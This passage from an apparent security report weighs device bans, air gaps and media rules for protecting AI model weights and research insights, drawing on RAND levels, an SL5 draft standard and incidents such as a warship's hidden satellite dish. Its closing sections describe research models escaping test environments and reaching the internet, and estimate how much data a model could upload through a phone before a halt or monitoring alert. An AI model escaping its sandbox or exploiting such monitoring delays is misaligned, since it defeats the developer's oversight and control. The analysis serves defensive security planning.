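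Locked ports and data diodes could not have prevented this, because a person can read a message on one system and type it into another. The inspectors also learned of an arrangement that was more directly relevant to device bans. Since 2018, the Pentagon has banned personal and government mobile devices from its secure spaces without an exemption. Hegseth's communications team told the inspectors that in February 2025 it had put his phone outside his office suite and run cables from it to a keyboard, mouse and monitor inside. This let him use the phone from his desk, and he said he wanted it for non-official messages.

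The team said that keeping the phone outside the secure office and running cables inside complied with the security rules. The inspectors could not determine whether it did, because staff had removed the system by late April and the inspectors never saw it in place. Keeping the phone outside protects conversations from its microphone. But the cables carried signals from an internet-connected device into the office, so safety depended on nobody plugging a cable into the wrong computer.

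The inspectors made no recommendation about Hegseth's conduct because, as DefenseScoop reports, they considered it "only one instance of an identified, DOD-wide issue". They had published seven reports in five years on staff who used unapproved messaging systems. The companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), reviewed the 48 recommendations in those reports and found that more than 20 were still open.

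#### The satellite dish on the USS Manchester

The Navy restricts internet access at sea to save bandwidth for military operations and to protect ships from cyberattack. In spring 2023, 17 chiefs (senior enlisted sailors) got around this by putting their own Starlink satellite dish on the warship USS Manchester. KPBS (2024) reports that the ship carries between 80 and 120 sailors, so the group was between a seventh and a fifth of the crew.

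Navy chiefs installed an unauthorized satellite dish on a warship so they could check sports scores, watch films and use social media. They disguised the network as a printer, according to Fortune (2024). ABC News' *Navy officer demoted after installing unauthorized satellite dish on warship* reports that the equipment cost $2,800 and that their leader, Grisel Marrero, was the ship's most senior enlisted sailor and a former information systems technician.

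Superiors grew suspicious and questioned Marrero. Navy Times' *How Navy chiefs conspired to get themselves illegal warship Wi-Fi* (2024) reports that she repeatedly failed to admit what she had done and gave the commanding officer falsified documents. The dish stayed in use until someone found it four months into the deployment.

The private Wi-Fi network would have connected the ship's official systems to the internet if someone had joined it with a computer that was also attached to those systems. Removing the radios from official computers would have guarded against that, but would not have kept the dish off the ship.

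Sites often rely on colleagues to notice and report a forbidden device. On the Manchester, many of the people best placed to do that were paying for the service. Radio detectors would have been more useful if someone outside the group had received the alarms. An AI developer could have the same problem if a research team's managers all wanted a faster way to move files.

### About 300 accidental connections a year

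The only published figure for how often isolated networks accidentally connect to the outside seems to come from one person. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, explains that many American secret and top-secret networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet. One expert told the researchers that such networks had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

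This figure is weak evidence because the researchers did not say which of the 32 experts they interviewed gave it, or whether it covers one network or many. Only six of the experts were national security officials who specialised in information security. The figure would mean nearly an event a day on a single network, but only one a year per network, on average, if it covers 300.

It is also unclear what counts as an event. It might be someone turning on a phone's hotspot, plugging a cable into the wrong socket or changing a firewall setting. A two-minute link between hourly tests would not appear in the figure. An AI developer therefore can't use the figure to estimate its own risk or to compare phones with other causes.

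Given the figure, even well-run air gaps probably fail sometimes. RAND warns that a capable attacker could exploit these events.

### Exceptions made under pressure

People also break device rules to get their work done. When the Covid pandemic began, some parts of the Defense Department were not ready for large numbers of staff to work from home. The department's Office of Inspector General reports that some employees used personal laptops, printers and phones. Later, Air Force personnel in Romania used personal devices to track military supplies for Ukraine because their command had not given them the equipment to do it through approved systems.

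The staff in Romania lacked the equipment, so more training would have been a poor remedy. The inspectors recommended supplying the equipment as well as improving the guidance.

Exceptions made during an emergency can also outlast it. In a review published in December 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found incomplete inventories, training records and user agreements for mobile devices approved for classified work. It traced these gaps to the rush to set up remote working during the pandemic. The Japanese army's headquarters at Itami likewise kept using the infected drive that it had registered during an earthquake response.

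At an AI site, an emergency is likely to be a stopped training run. If a cluster has 100,000 chips that each cost two dollars an hour to run, every idle hour wastes $200,000. The manager on duty will be under great pressure to allow an internet-connected laptop if the vendor's engineer can't find the fault without one.

An attacker could create that pressure on purpose. RAND describes how someone might disrupt an important service, expecting staff to connect outside debugging equipment to an isolated system. The attacker would need a way to cause the fault, such as sabotaged hardware or help from an insider, and would also need to have compromised the equipment that staff connect. RAND gives no example of such an attack, so it is best treated as a plausible threat rather than a common one.

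The fault could look like an ordinary breakdown, such as a failed cooling controller or a corrupted update, and staff would naturally concentrate on getting the cluster running again. A site can prepare by keeping diagnostic laptops and spare parts inside, and by practising repairs without a connection. It can also require that any exception be approved by someone who is not responsible for restoring the service. Making exceptions expire automatically would help in cases like the unlocked rack, where the repair ended but nobody restored the protection.

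### What works without memory and goodwill

RAND recommends enforcing security rules through software wherever possible instead of instructing people to follow them, for example by having computers disable their USB ports for unapproved devices. It also cites millions of emails meant for the US military, whose addresses end in ".mil", that people sent to addresses in Mali, which end in ".ml". The senders presumably knew the right address, and more training would not have stopped them all from mistyping it.

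Leaving a phone in a locker also depends on memory. Suppose 300 people each enter an isolated area twice a day, 250 days a year, and forget to leave their phones behind once in every 10,000 entries. That is an excellent record for any individual, but 15 phones would still get inside over the year. Most would do no harm. A guard or detector at the door is there to catch them, because it is unrealistic to expect people to be more careful than that.

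Labels on media, signs on server racks, rules against unknown drives and instructions to encrypt files all depend on what people remember and are willing to do. By contrast, write-once discs, software that enforces encryption and computers without radios work regardless of what the user remembers or wants.

These technical controls still need someone to install and maintain them. The missile-defence sites did not use encryption software, although it had been available to them for years. Sites still have to rely on searches and colleagues to stop people from photographing screens.

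Little public data exists on how well searches and lockers work. The published inspections include no figures for how often guards miss phones or memory cards, and no AI developer appears to have released such figures for its own sites. There is also no public failure rate for transfer stations, since calculating one would require knowing how much malware got past them.

A site can partly measure how well its device rules hold by asking testers to try to carry harmless phones and drives past the guards. It would need many trials, because even if the guards caught the device in all of 50 attempts, the site could be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 6% of devices hidden in the same way.

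## What do AI security standards require, and is it worth the cost?

The main published guides to protecting AI secrets let researchers keep a phone at their desk unless the developer wants to stop foreign intelligence services, in which case the guides ban personal devices from the most sensitive rooms. None of the guides is binding. RAND's 2024 study describes what each level of protection for model weights would probably require, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did the same for algorithmic insights in 2026. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard covers only the strongest attackers. Experts mostly accept that the strictest rules would slow research down, but they disagree about whether protecting the secrets is worth the delay.

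### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level is the protection a developer would need against attacks in the category with the same number.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
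| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Intelligence agencies on standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The strongest states on their top priorities | SL5 |

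The OC categories describe operations rather than countries. According to RAND, the strongest states can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of their operations reach OC5. If a developer's secrets are useful to such a state but not among its top priorities, the developer would therefore face OC4 operations.

OC3 includes both insiders and criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. A disgruntled senior researcher has much less money than a criminal group, but already has a badge and an account.

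RAND expects a system at SL4 to stop most standard operations by intelligence agencies, but says only that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones. In 2024 it thought SL5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The levels are based on interviews and published evidence of past attacks. RAND generally put each security measure at the lowest level where attackers can carry out the attack it blocks, then adjusted the result after consulting experts again. The levels are informed judgements about which precautions belong together, and RAND did not test whether a site that meets SL4 keeps an intelligence agency out. The experts agreed much more about the lower levels than about SL4 and SL5, which contain most of the device bans.

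### How the device rules tighten

The table shows the main device rules at each level. The levels are cumulative, so a site at SL5 also follows the rules for SL4 and below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their own levels insight security levels (ISLs) and assume a developer has also protected its weights.

| Level | Model weights (RAND) | Algorithmic insights (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) |
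|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weights stay on servers, and staff learn not to plug in unfamiliar devices | The company manages the phones and laptops that staff use for research systems |
| 3 | Computers reject unapproved USB devices, and guards sweep the premises for unauthorised devices | No personal devices for research work, and no removable media except under tight control |
| 4 | No phones or other digital devices near the machines that hold the weights | No personal electronics in designated rooms, and searches at the exit |
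| 5 | Frequent inspections of isolated machines, and strict limits on outgoing media | Controlled media between separate compartments, with two people involved |

#### Devices near the weights

The sweeps at SL3 are for devices that someone has left behind. RAND suggests doing them about once a month, which could find a hidden transmitter but would almost certainly miss a phone that someone brings in and takes home the same day.

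SL3 also includes a small version of an isolated environment. Researchers who need to work freely with the weights can do so on a network with no outside connections, in a room where security staff stop storage devices from entering or leaving. RAND would limit this access to 50 people. The arrangement works because nobody can carry much of a weights file in their head or on paper. But RAND concedes that it may become harder to ensure that people carry no digital technology.

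The general ban starts at SL4, which forbids bringing phones, laptops and USB sticks into the area around the machines that hold the weights. RAND lets sites choose how strict to be in the wider area around the network. For example, a site could ban all guests' phones but make exceptions for employees. Exceptions for employees are more dangerous than exceptions for guests, because employees know which files matter and come back every day.

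At the same level, technicians remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the protected machines, and either remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Hardware also limits how much data can leave over the network in a year, for example to 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day across all users, which is enough for a research team's written results but not for a popular chatbot.

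At SL5, RAND adds inspections of the machines inside the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden devices and swapped cables. The inspections are meant to catch tampering, including by people allowed in the room. They don't cover employees' phones, which the SL4 ban already keeps out. Nobody may work with the system alone.

SL5 also deals with the emergency exceptions that have undermined device rules elsewhere. RAND would not let staff connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to find the fault when the system has stopped working.

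#### Removable media at SL5

SL5 still allows removable media. When information has to leave the isolated network, several people review it and approve the transfer. The data must be encrypted, and RAND wants each disc or drive to have a capacity of no more than a hundredth of the size of the full weights. For a one-terabyte model the limit is ten gigabytes, so an ordinary DVD would be allowed, but nearly any modern USB drive would be too big.

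No more than 50 gigabytes may leave the isolated network each month by all routes combined. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 20 months to get out. RAND warns that a thief could store each weight in four bits and still have a fairly good model, which would cut the time to ten months if the original uses eight bits per weight. A fixed monthly allowance protects very large models well, but for a one-terabyte model, 50 gigabytes is twelve times what the example SL4 limit lets out over the network. The site would therefore rely heavily on the people who approve each disc.

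#### Insights and the phone on the desk

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict removable media at ISL3. They would also ban personal devices from any work involving sensitive insights and have staff periodically take apart some high-risk computers to look for hidden radios or storage.

ISL3 bans people from connecting personal devices to the company's systems, but it does not stop a researcher from keeping a personal phone beside the workstation. ISL3 also limits screenshots on the computer, but somebody with a phone can photograph the screen, as Chen did with TSMC's files. People have to leave personal phones outside only at ISL4, and only for rooms that the developer has designated.

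Leaving phone bans until ISL4 is hard to justify, because ISL3 is supposed to stop insiders. The delay makes sense for weights, which nobody can usefully photograph, but one picture can be enough to steal an insight. Phone lockers also cost much less than some ISL3 measures, such as software that learns each employee's normal behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not intend the levels as a strict order of priority, so a developer mainly worried about insiders could ban phones from its most sensitive rooms before adopting the rest of ISL4.

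At ISL4, guards may use walk-through detectors and search bags and clothing for drives, printouts and photographs as people leave the secure rooms. People can still bring in company-managed devices, which leaves a loophole because company phones have cameras too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want phones used for this work to run in a hardened mode, such as Apple's Lockdown Mode, but Lockdown Mode does not turn off the camera. A developer would have to disable the camera separately or keep company phones out as well.

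At ISL5, removable media become an official way to move files again. The developer's most sensitive research is divided into physically separate compartments, and staff can transfer data between them only through approved physical channels such as controlled drives. Two people take part in each transfer, check the contents before and after, and record it. Because stricter separation requires staff to carry drives more often, a developer at ISL5 needs better media procedures than one at ISL3, which can refuse nearly every request to use removable media.

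### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its planned results include a draft standard, a roadmap and working prototypes of new security measures, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is version 0.1, dated March 2026.

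#### A ban that reaches researchers' desks

The draft divides a site into Red Zones, where people may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. The air-gapped network contains smaller isolated networks, called "Weight Enclaves", for the machines that work directly with the most sensitive models.

Thiergart and colleagues allow no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment in a Red Zone. All equipment must use cables, and technicians must remove or disable any radios. This rule excludes phones, smartwatches, earbuds and most unmodified laptops.

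The wording doesn't clearly exclude ordinary USB drives, which have no radio, camera or microphone, so a developer would need a separate rule for them. It also covers Bluetooth hearing aids and makes no exception for them, so a developer would have to work out its own procedure for medical devices or borrow the one US intelligence agencies use.

The ban would affect far more people than the SL4 ban around the weights. Every place where someone can use the protected network has to be in a Red Zone, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Researchers who use the network would therefore spend their working day without a phone, even if they never go near the servers.

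The draft's rules on escorts and two-person presence would also apply in these offices. Thiergart and colleagues require an escort for anyone without the highest of five internal clearances, which they describe as meant for custodians of the weights. Taken literally, this rule means that an ordinary researcher would need a custodian nearby all day, or the developer would have to give hundreds of people the top clearance, which would make it less meaningful. Neither seems practical, and a later version will probably have to separate the rules for offices from those for server rooms.

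Enforcement could also be weak. A government official accredits a SCIF, but under the draft a company's own chief security officer or site security manager can accredit its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The person deciding whether to grant an exception for a senior researcher's phone would work for the same company as the researcher, and perhaps for the same boss.

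#### The limit on outgoing data sends disks out of the door

The draft's limit on outgoing data applies at the edge of each Weight Enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on a figure, because the right limit depends on the model's size and on how long the developer wants a theft to take. The limit is more dependable than monitoring because it works even if nobody notices the attempted theft.

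Researchers can keep legitimate traffic small. For example, they can send the model's answer without its written reasoning, or summarise results before they leave the enclave. They can also have the protected model plan an experiment and let less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

Larger transfers still have to go by encrypted disk, and enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection. If two sites trained a trillion-parameter model together and sent each other updates of two bytes per parameter, each shipment would contain two terabytes, more than a one-terabyte weights file. One exchange a day would require more than 700 shipments a year.

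The limit prevents someone from stealing the weights over the network, but under the exception to it, staff routinely carry disks big enough to hold them. Encryption does not protect against someone who puts the wrong file on the disk, because a guard at the door cannot tell encrypted updates from encrypted weights. Somebody has to check the contents before encryption, on a machine the requester does not control. Thiergart and colleagues require two people, one of them a custodian, to authorise operations on the weights, which helps if the rule also covers loading the disk.

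RAND takes nearly the opposite approach at SL5. It requires ordinary media to be far too small to hold the weights, and lets the weights leave the isolated network only inside a tamper-resistant device that can run the model but cannot output its weights. This would be safer, since someone who stole the device could not copy the weights. But RAND knew of no such device in 2024, while encrypted disks are already on sale. A developer that followed the draft today would have a workable system, but it would depend on couriers and encryption keys.

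#### No section on media protection

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls. It covers ten of the catalogue's families but omits media protection, which deals with labelling, storing, transporting and wiping media. For physical transfers, they ask only for encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards".

They omitted media because they limited the first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, not because they consider media unimportant. They expect a complete standard to include most controls from existing high-security baselines, such as the US military's requirements for cloud services that handle secret data.

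The existing baselines can supply rules for labels, locked containers and wiping, but they were not written for a company that might move terabytes of model updates every day. A later version of the draft could usefully specify how large a disk may be, who checks its contents before encryption, and whether a disk that has been to another site may come back.

### What developers say they do

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put more than 100 security controls in place under a standard it calls ASL-3. These included requiring two people to authorise access to model weights, allowing only approved software on company computers, and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic aimed the protections mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. The examples concern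 software and network traffic, so they don't show what an employee can bring into a sensitive room.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the RAND scale directly, recommending security roughly in line with SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research at Google. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes a ban on phones near the weights, but Google DeepMind could aim for equivalent protection without adopting every measure.

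The ban on data-bearing devices that OpenAI described in 2024 was for data centres. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had begun to check fingerprints at the doors of some rooms and was keeping some of its technology on offline computers. Fingerprint checks keep unauthorised people out but don't stop employees from bringing in their phones.

Staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, including the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic. Thiergart and colleagues caution that being named in the acknowledgements does not imply endorsing everything in the draft. Still, the staff's involvement suggests that the companies take the possibility of much stricter rules seriously.

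An outsider cannot tell from these statements whether a researcher may keep a phone beside a workstation, how often managers grant exceptions, or whether guards search anyone. The companies may have stricter rules than they describe. RAND advises developers at SL4 to treat important details of how they protect the weights as sensitive, so a company's silence about a rule is weak evidence that the rule does not exist.

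Developers could publish more without helping attackers much. The US government's rules for SCIFs are public, including which kinds of pager an official may allow inside. A spy learns little from reading that a room has lockers outside it, since any visitor can see them. Developers have more reason to keep secret where the detectors are and when searches happen. If they published the basic rules, employees and regulators could at least notice when a company stopped following them.

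### Why experts disagree about the cost

Experts agreed on most of the basic precautions in both studies. In the 2024 study, they disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND reports that they particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts said the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some called an excellent safeguard and others called ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

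Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts' opinions on physical measures varied partly with their professional background. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states.

Each group may be judging from the attacks it knows about. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. If they are right, people who rely on published cases will underestimate the danger. But outsiders cannot check secret evidence, and intelligence officers may overestimate how often anyone would use their profession's methods against a company.

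Experts who wanted strong security generally did not deny that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally did not deny that it was needed against the strongest attackers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the remaining dispute is over whether a particular developer's insights are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

#### A rough break-even calculation

Neither study measures how much a device ban or an air gap would slow research, so any calculation has to start from assumptions. Suppose full isolation slows a developer's research by 10%, a loss of 1.2 months of progress each year, and a successful theft would give a rival eight months' worth of the developer's progress. If a month lost matters as much as a month the rival gains, isolation is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 15 percentage points.

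A phone ban takes up much less research time. If each researcher loses ten minutes of an eight-hour day to lockers and missed messages, the developer loses about 2% of its research time, or a quarter of a month a year. To be worth it, the ban would then have to lower the yearly chance of theft by only about three percentage points.

| Measure | Assumed slowdown | Progress lost per year | Break-even cut in the yearly chance of theft |
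|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | 10% | 1.2 months | 15 percentage points |
| Phone ban in research areas | 2% | 0.25 months | 3 percentage points |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If isolation slowed research by 30%, as it might, it would have to lower the chance of theft by 45 percentage points to be worth it. A phone ban blocks fewer kinds of theft than isolation does, so it may not lower the chance by even three points at a company where people talk freely about their work over lunch. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the public if criminals or a hostile state obtain a dangerous model. That harm could be much larger than the developer's own loss, which gives governments a reason to want more security than a company would choose.

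Even so, the calculation shows why developers should judge phone bans and air gaps separately. The objection that an air gap would cut researchers off from the internet doesn't apply to phone lockers.

#### Is isolated work bearable?

A former developer on an Israeli military air-gapped network has called such work annoying but doable. This is some evidence that people can write software without the internet, though it is only one person's experience. An army can also order people to work this way, whereas an AI researcher who dislikes it can move to a competitor. Research that depends on new papers, datasets and software packages every week would probably suffer more than work on a stable military system.

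AI developers have an advantage over most organisations that isolate their work because they can run their own models inside the isolated network. Programmers now rely heavily on AI assistants, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban cloud-based coding assistants at ISL4, which would deprive an ordinary company of its best tools.

The cost may also fall as AI companies change. OpenAI objected to taking weights offline mainly because customers have to reach them over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to automating AI research, for which a model is worth more as an internal researcher than as a product. Such a developer could keep its best model isolated and sell access to an older one, though it would give up some revenue.

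Phone bans are mild compared with some other measures for the highest security levels. For ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions, and possibly on-site living quarters. Many researchers would resign rather than accept these. If a developer lost its best people to a less secure rival, its secrets could be less protected than before, because those people would take much of what they know with them.

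#### Would any of it stop a determined state?

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make strict device rules useless against the attackers they are meant for. Others thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, which would make strict rules unnecessary.

The pessimists have good evidence. Stuxnet reached a guarded underground plant, and Agent.BTZ reached classified American networks. Each additional attack also costs a state little once it has built the tools, because it can reuse, for example, a zero-day for iPhones against one company after another.

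The rules can be worthwhile even if they don't make theft impossible. A state that can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5, has to choose its targets carefully if OC4 is no longer enough. Locking phones outside also removes some of the savings a state gets from reusing exploits. A stockpiled iPhone exploit can't record a meeting if the phone is in a locker outside, so the state would have to recruit an employee instead. Recruitment is slow, has to start afresh at each company, and exposes the spy to people who might report the approach.

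This argument supports rules that force attackers to use more expensive methods, so it doesn't justify spending heavily to block one route while leaving a cheaper one open. For example, a developer that shields its rooms against radio emissions but gives a thousand people access to its training code has probably spent its money in the wrong place.

### Ban devices everywhere, in a few rooms, or later

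A developer that wants stricter device rules could apply them to a whole site. This would be easiest for guards to enforce, because any phone past the entrance would break the rules. It would also protect conversations in corridors and canteens. But it would inconvenience people who never see anything sensitive and so have little reason to cooperate. Staff who resent a rule look for ways around it, as the sailors with the satellite dish did. A site-wide ban makes most sense at a data centre or a separate research site where nearly everyone handles protected material.

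Banning devices in a few rooms costs less and works well for model weights, because a developer can decide which machines hold them. It works less well for insights, because researchers develop ideas in offices, at home and over lunch. The ban protects an insight only if people also keep their notes and discussions in the room. If a developer moves more projects into protected rooms, the bans gradually cover most of the research staff. The SL5 draft would have much the same effect, since anyone using the protected network has to be in a Red Zone.

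The SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare now and tighten security later. Thiergart and colleagues want a developer to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The US government takes longer than that to accredit a SCIF, so the secure rooms would have to exist already. The developer would also need to have vetted staff and suitable chips in place, since manufacturers have to design security features into a chip before they make it. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

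A serious weakness of waiting is that a developer can't undo a theft. An attacker who expects stricter rules has a reason to act sooner, and an employee whom a foreign intelligence service placed in the company before the rules tightened may still be there afterward. The developer would also have to inspect or replace any equipment it moved from the open network to the isolated one.

Device bans take much less preparation than shielded buildings. A developer can install lockers and block USB ports within weeks, and can lift the ban just as quickly if it does more harm than good. For most developers, it therefore makes sense to ban personal devices now in the rooms where people work on the weights or the most valuable insights, and to start on the buildings, staff vetting and chips that a wider ban would need.

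A developer could also measure how much the rules for a Red Zone slow research. One research team could work under the rules for two months while a similar team works as usual, and the developer could compare how much each gets done. Two teams are too few for a precise answer, but the developer would learn which rules people found hardest to follow and could fix those before applying the rules to everyone.

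## How does capable AI change the risk?

Attackers can use more capable AI to find flaws in phones, laptops and USB software more quickly. The models inside an isolated environment are also getting better at using any connection that people leave open or bring in.

### AI-found flaws in phones and computers

Software makers fixed unusually large numbers of flaws in 2026, partly because AI tools were finding them. Apple's September updates fixed more than 260, a record for the company, according to Antipov (2026), in *Абсолютный антирекорд компании Apple. 260+ уязвимостей и почти вся экосистема под патчами*. Developers of the Linux kernel, which most training clusters run, patched more than a thousand in a single month, according to a speech by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming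 months, warns cyber chief*. In early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers exploited.

There is direct evidence that AI is involved for phones and laptops. Apple credited Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other AI tools in the notes to its July updates (Mendes (2026), in *Claude, Codex, and other AI tools credited in today’s Apple security releases*). Those updates fixed 30 flaws in the kernel, according to the Israeli news site mako. The Coruna attack package exploits this part of the iPhone. In June, Apple released some fixes earlier than planned because of the risk of AI-assisted hacking (Mendes (2026), in *Apple accelerates security updates in response to AI-powered hacking risks*).

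The Linux kernel includes the drivers that load when someone plugs in a USB device, so some of the thousand flaws were probably in code that a malicious drive or fake keyboard could reach. This is an inference, and the total doesn't show how many were. Many of the others would be useless to an attacker whose only way in is a USB port.

Once a defender fixes a flaw, spies can no longer use it on an updated phone. This matters most for expensive attacks that need several flaws at once, such as Operation Triangulation, which used four. Suppose a spy agency holds a similar set, the attack fails if any one of the four flaws is fixed, and defenders have a 2% chance each month of finding each flaw. The set then has a 38% chance of lasting a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10%, the set's chance of lasting a year falls to less than 1%.

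Attackers can also use AI to find new flaws, so it isn't obvious whether they or defenders will gain more. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. An isolated site can decide what to do about phones without predicting which side will benefit more, because leaving them in a locker outside the door keeps a hijacked phone out of the room whether a person or a model found the flaw.

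### Faster and cheaper attacks on connected networks

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents, often running on cheap open models, search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The agents worked faster than people and searched more thoroughly. But the NCSC judged that the weaknesses were not new, that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect because they were noisy, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

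A week later, the NCSC published a more pessimistic assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test the UK's AI Security Institute had built, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaw. The two statements are compatible, because the first describes what attackers were doing to real organisations and the second what the best models can do in a test. Still, the reassuring part of the November judgement could soon be out of date if attackers get models as good as those two.

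Neither statement is evidence that AI has helped anyone cross an air gap. Faisal (2026) explains in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that the incidents in November involved internet-facing services. An agent working over the internet can't reach a computer with no connection. If an employee carries a drive across once a week, the agent's speed doesn't make those trips more frequent.

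AI is more likely to help attackers on the connected side, where most USB attacks begin. Some of the November attacks gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. An attacker who can easily get into many office computers has a better chance of reaching one whose user also moves files to an isolated network. AI could also make the malware easier to write. ESET attributed all 17 of the air-gap frameworks it studied to advanced persistent threats, and a smaller group with good coding models might now be able to build something similar. In RAND's terms, a criminal group might be able to run an operation that used to need an intelligence agency's budget. This is speculation, and many criminals would have little use for what they found. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals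 much.

### Isolated machines get the fixes late

The NCSC now wants organisations to install security fixes within hours. An isolated site can rarely do that, because staff have to carry each fix in by hand. If Linux developers kept fixing a thousand flaws a month, a site that updated every three months would be about 3,000 fixes behind just before each update. Most of those flaws would be in features or hardware that the site doesn't use.

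The delay in patching isolated machines is more dangerous than it used to be. A published fix shows attackers where the old flaw was, and AI will probably shorten the time they need to build an attack on unpatched versions. Many of the frameworks in ESET's study already relied on flaws that had a patch. The surge in discoveries therefore makes an employee's phone safer, because it can update overnight, but may make an isolated workstation less safe.

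A site can reduce the problem by updating its transfer stations first, since those are the machines that outside drives plug into. It can also remove drivers for types of USB device that it never uses, so that flaws in them no longer matter. AI developers can also have their own models test incoming fixes and look for flaws in the site's software, an option that most isolated sites lack. OpenAI said in August that it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. If the only model capable enough for this work is the one that the site was built to contain, the developer has to decide how far to trust it with the site's security.

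### The research model that got online

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in 2026, for different reasons. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the first pause followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments.

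The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that a research model found a gap in the network filtering during a training task that involved searching the web, and reached a public chatbot service. The model was already supposed to be offline, with its traffic going to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's monitors detected the access, and the company stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools.

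OpenAI attributed the failure to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". None of these accounts ties it to a phone, a USB drive or any other personal device. The incident is evidence about firewalls and filters, and it supports the argument for a real air gap.

OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access since then. It also told its strongest models to try to escape the new environment. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). The company does not claim that its environments are impossible to breach (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state says were at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped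 testing environments.

### What a phone could undo

OpenAI's network barriers stand between its research machines and the internet. If a technician shared a phone's internet connection with one of those machines, perhaps only to download a driver, traffic could bypass the barriers. A bypass would be worst during training because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains, a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training.

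Even if a phone bypassed the outer network's isolation, the model would still be inside a sandbox and a virtual machine, which do not depend on that network. A hotspot on a researcher's workstation would matter only if the model could send something to that workstation. OpenAI also monitors what its research models do, so it might notice a model using a connection that nobody knew about.

OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, a phone with the upload speed assumed earlier, 50 megabits a second, could upload about 220 megabytes. That is roughly one five-thousandth of a one-terabyte weights file, but far more than a model would need to send a message, a password or a short program. The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system gives the order. In August, OpenAI was aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring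 system flagging a concern. In half an hour, the same phone could upload about 11 gigabytes, or just over 1% of the weights.

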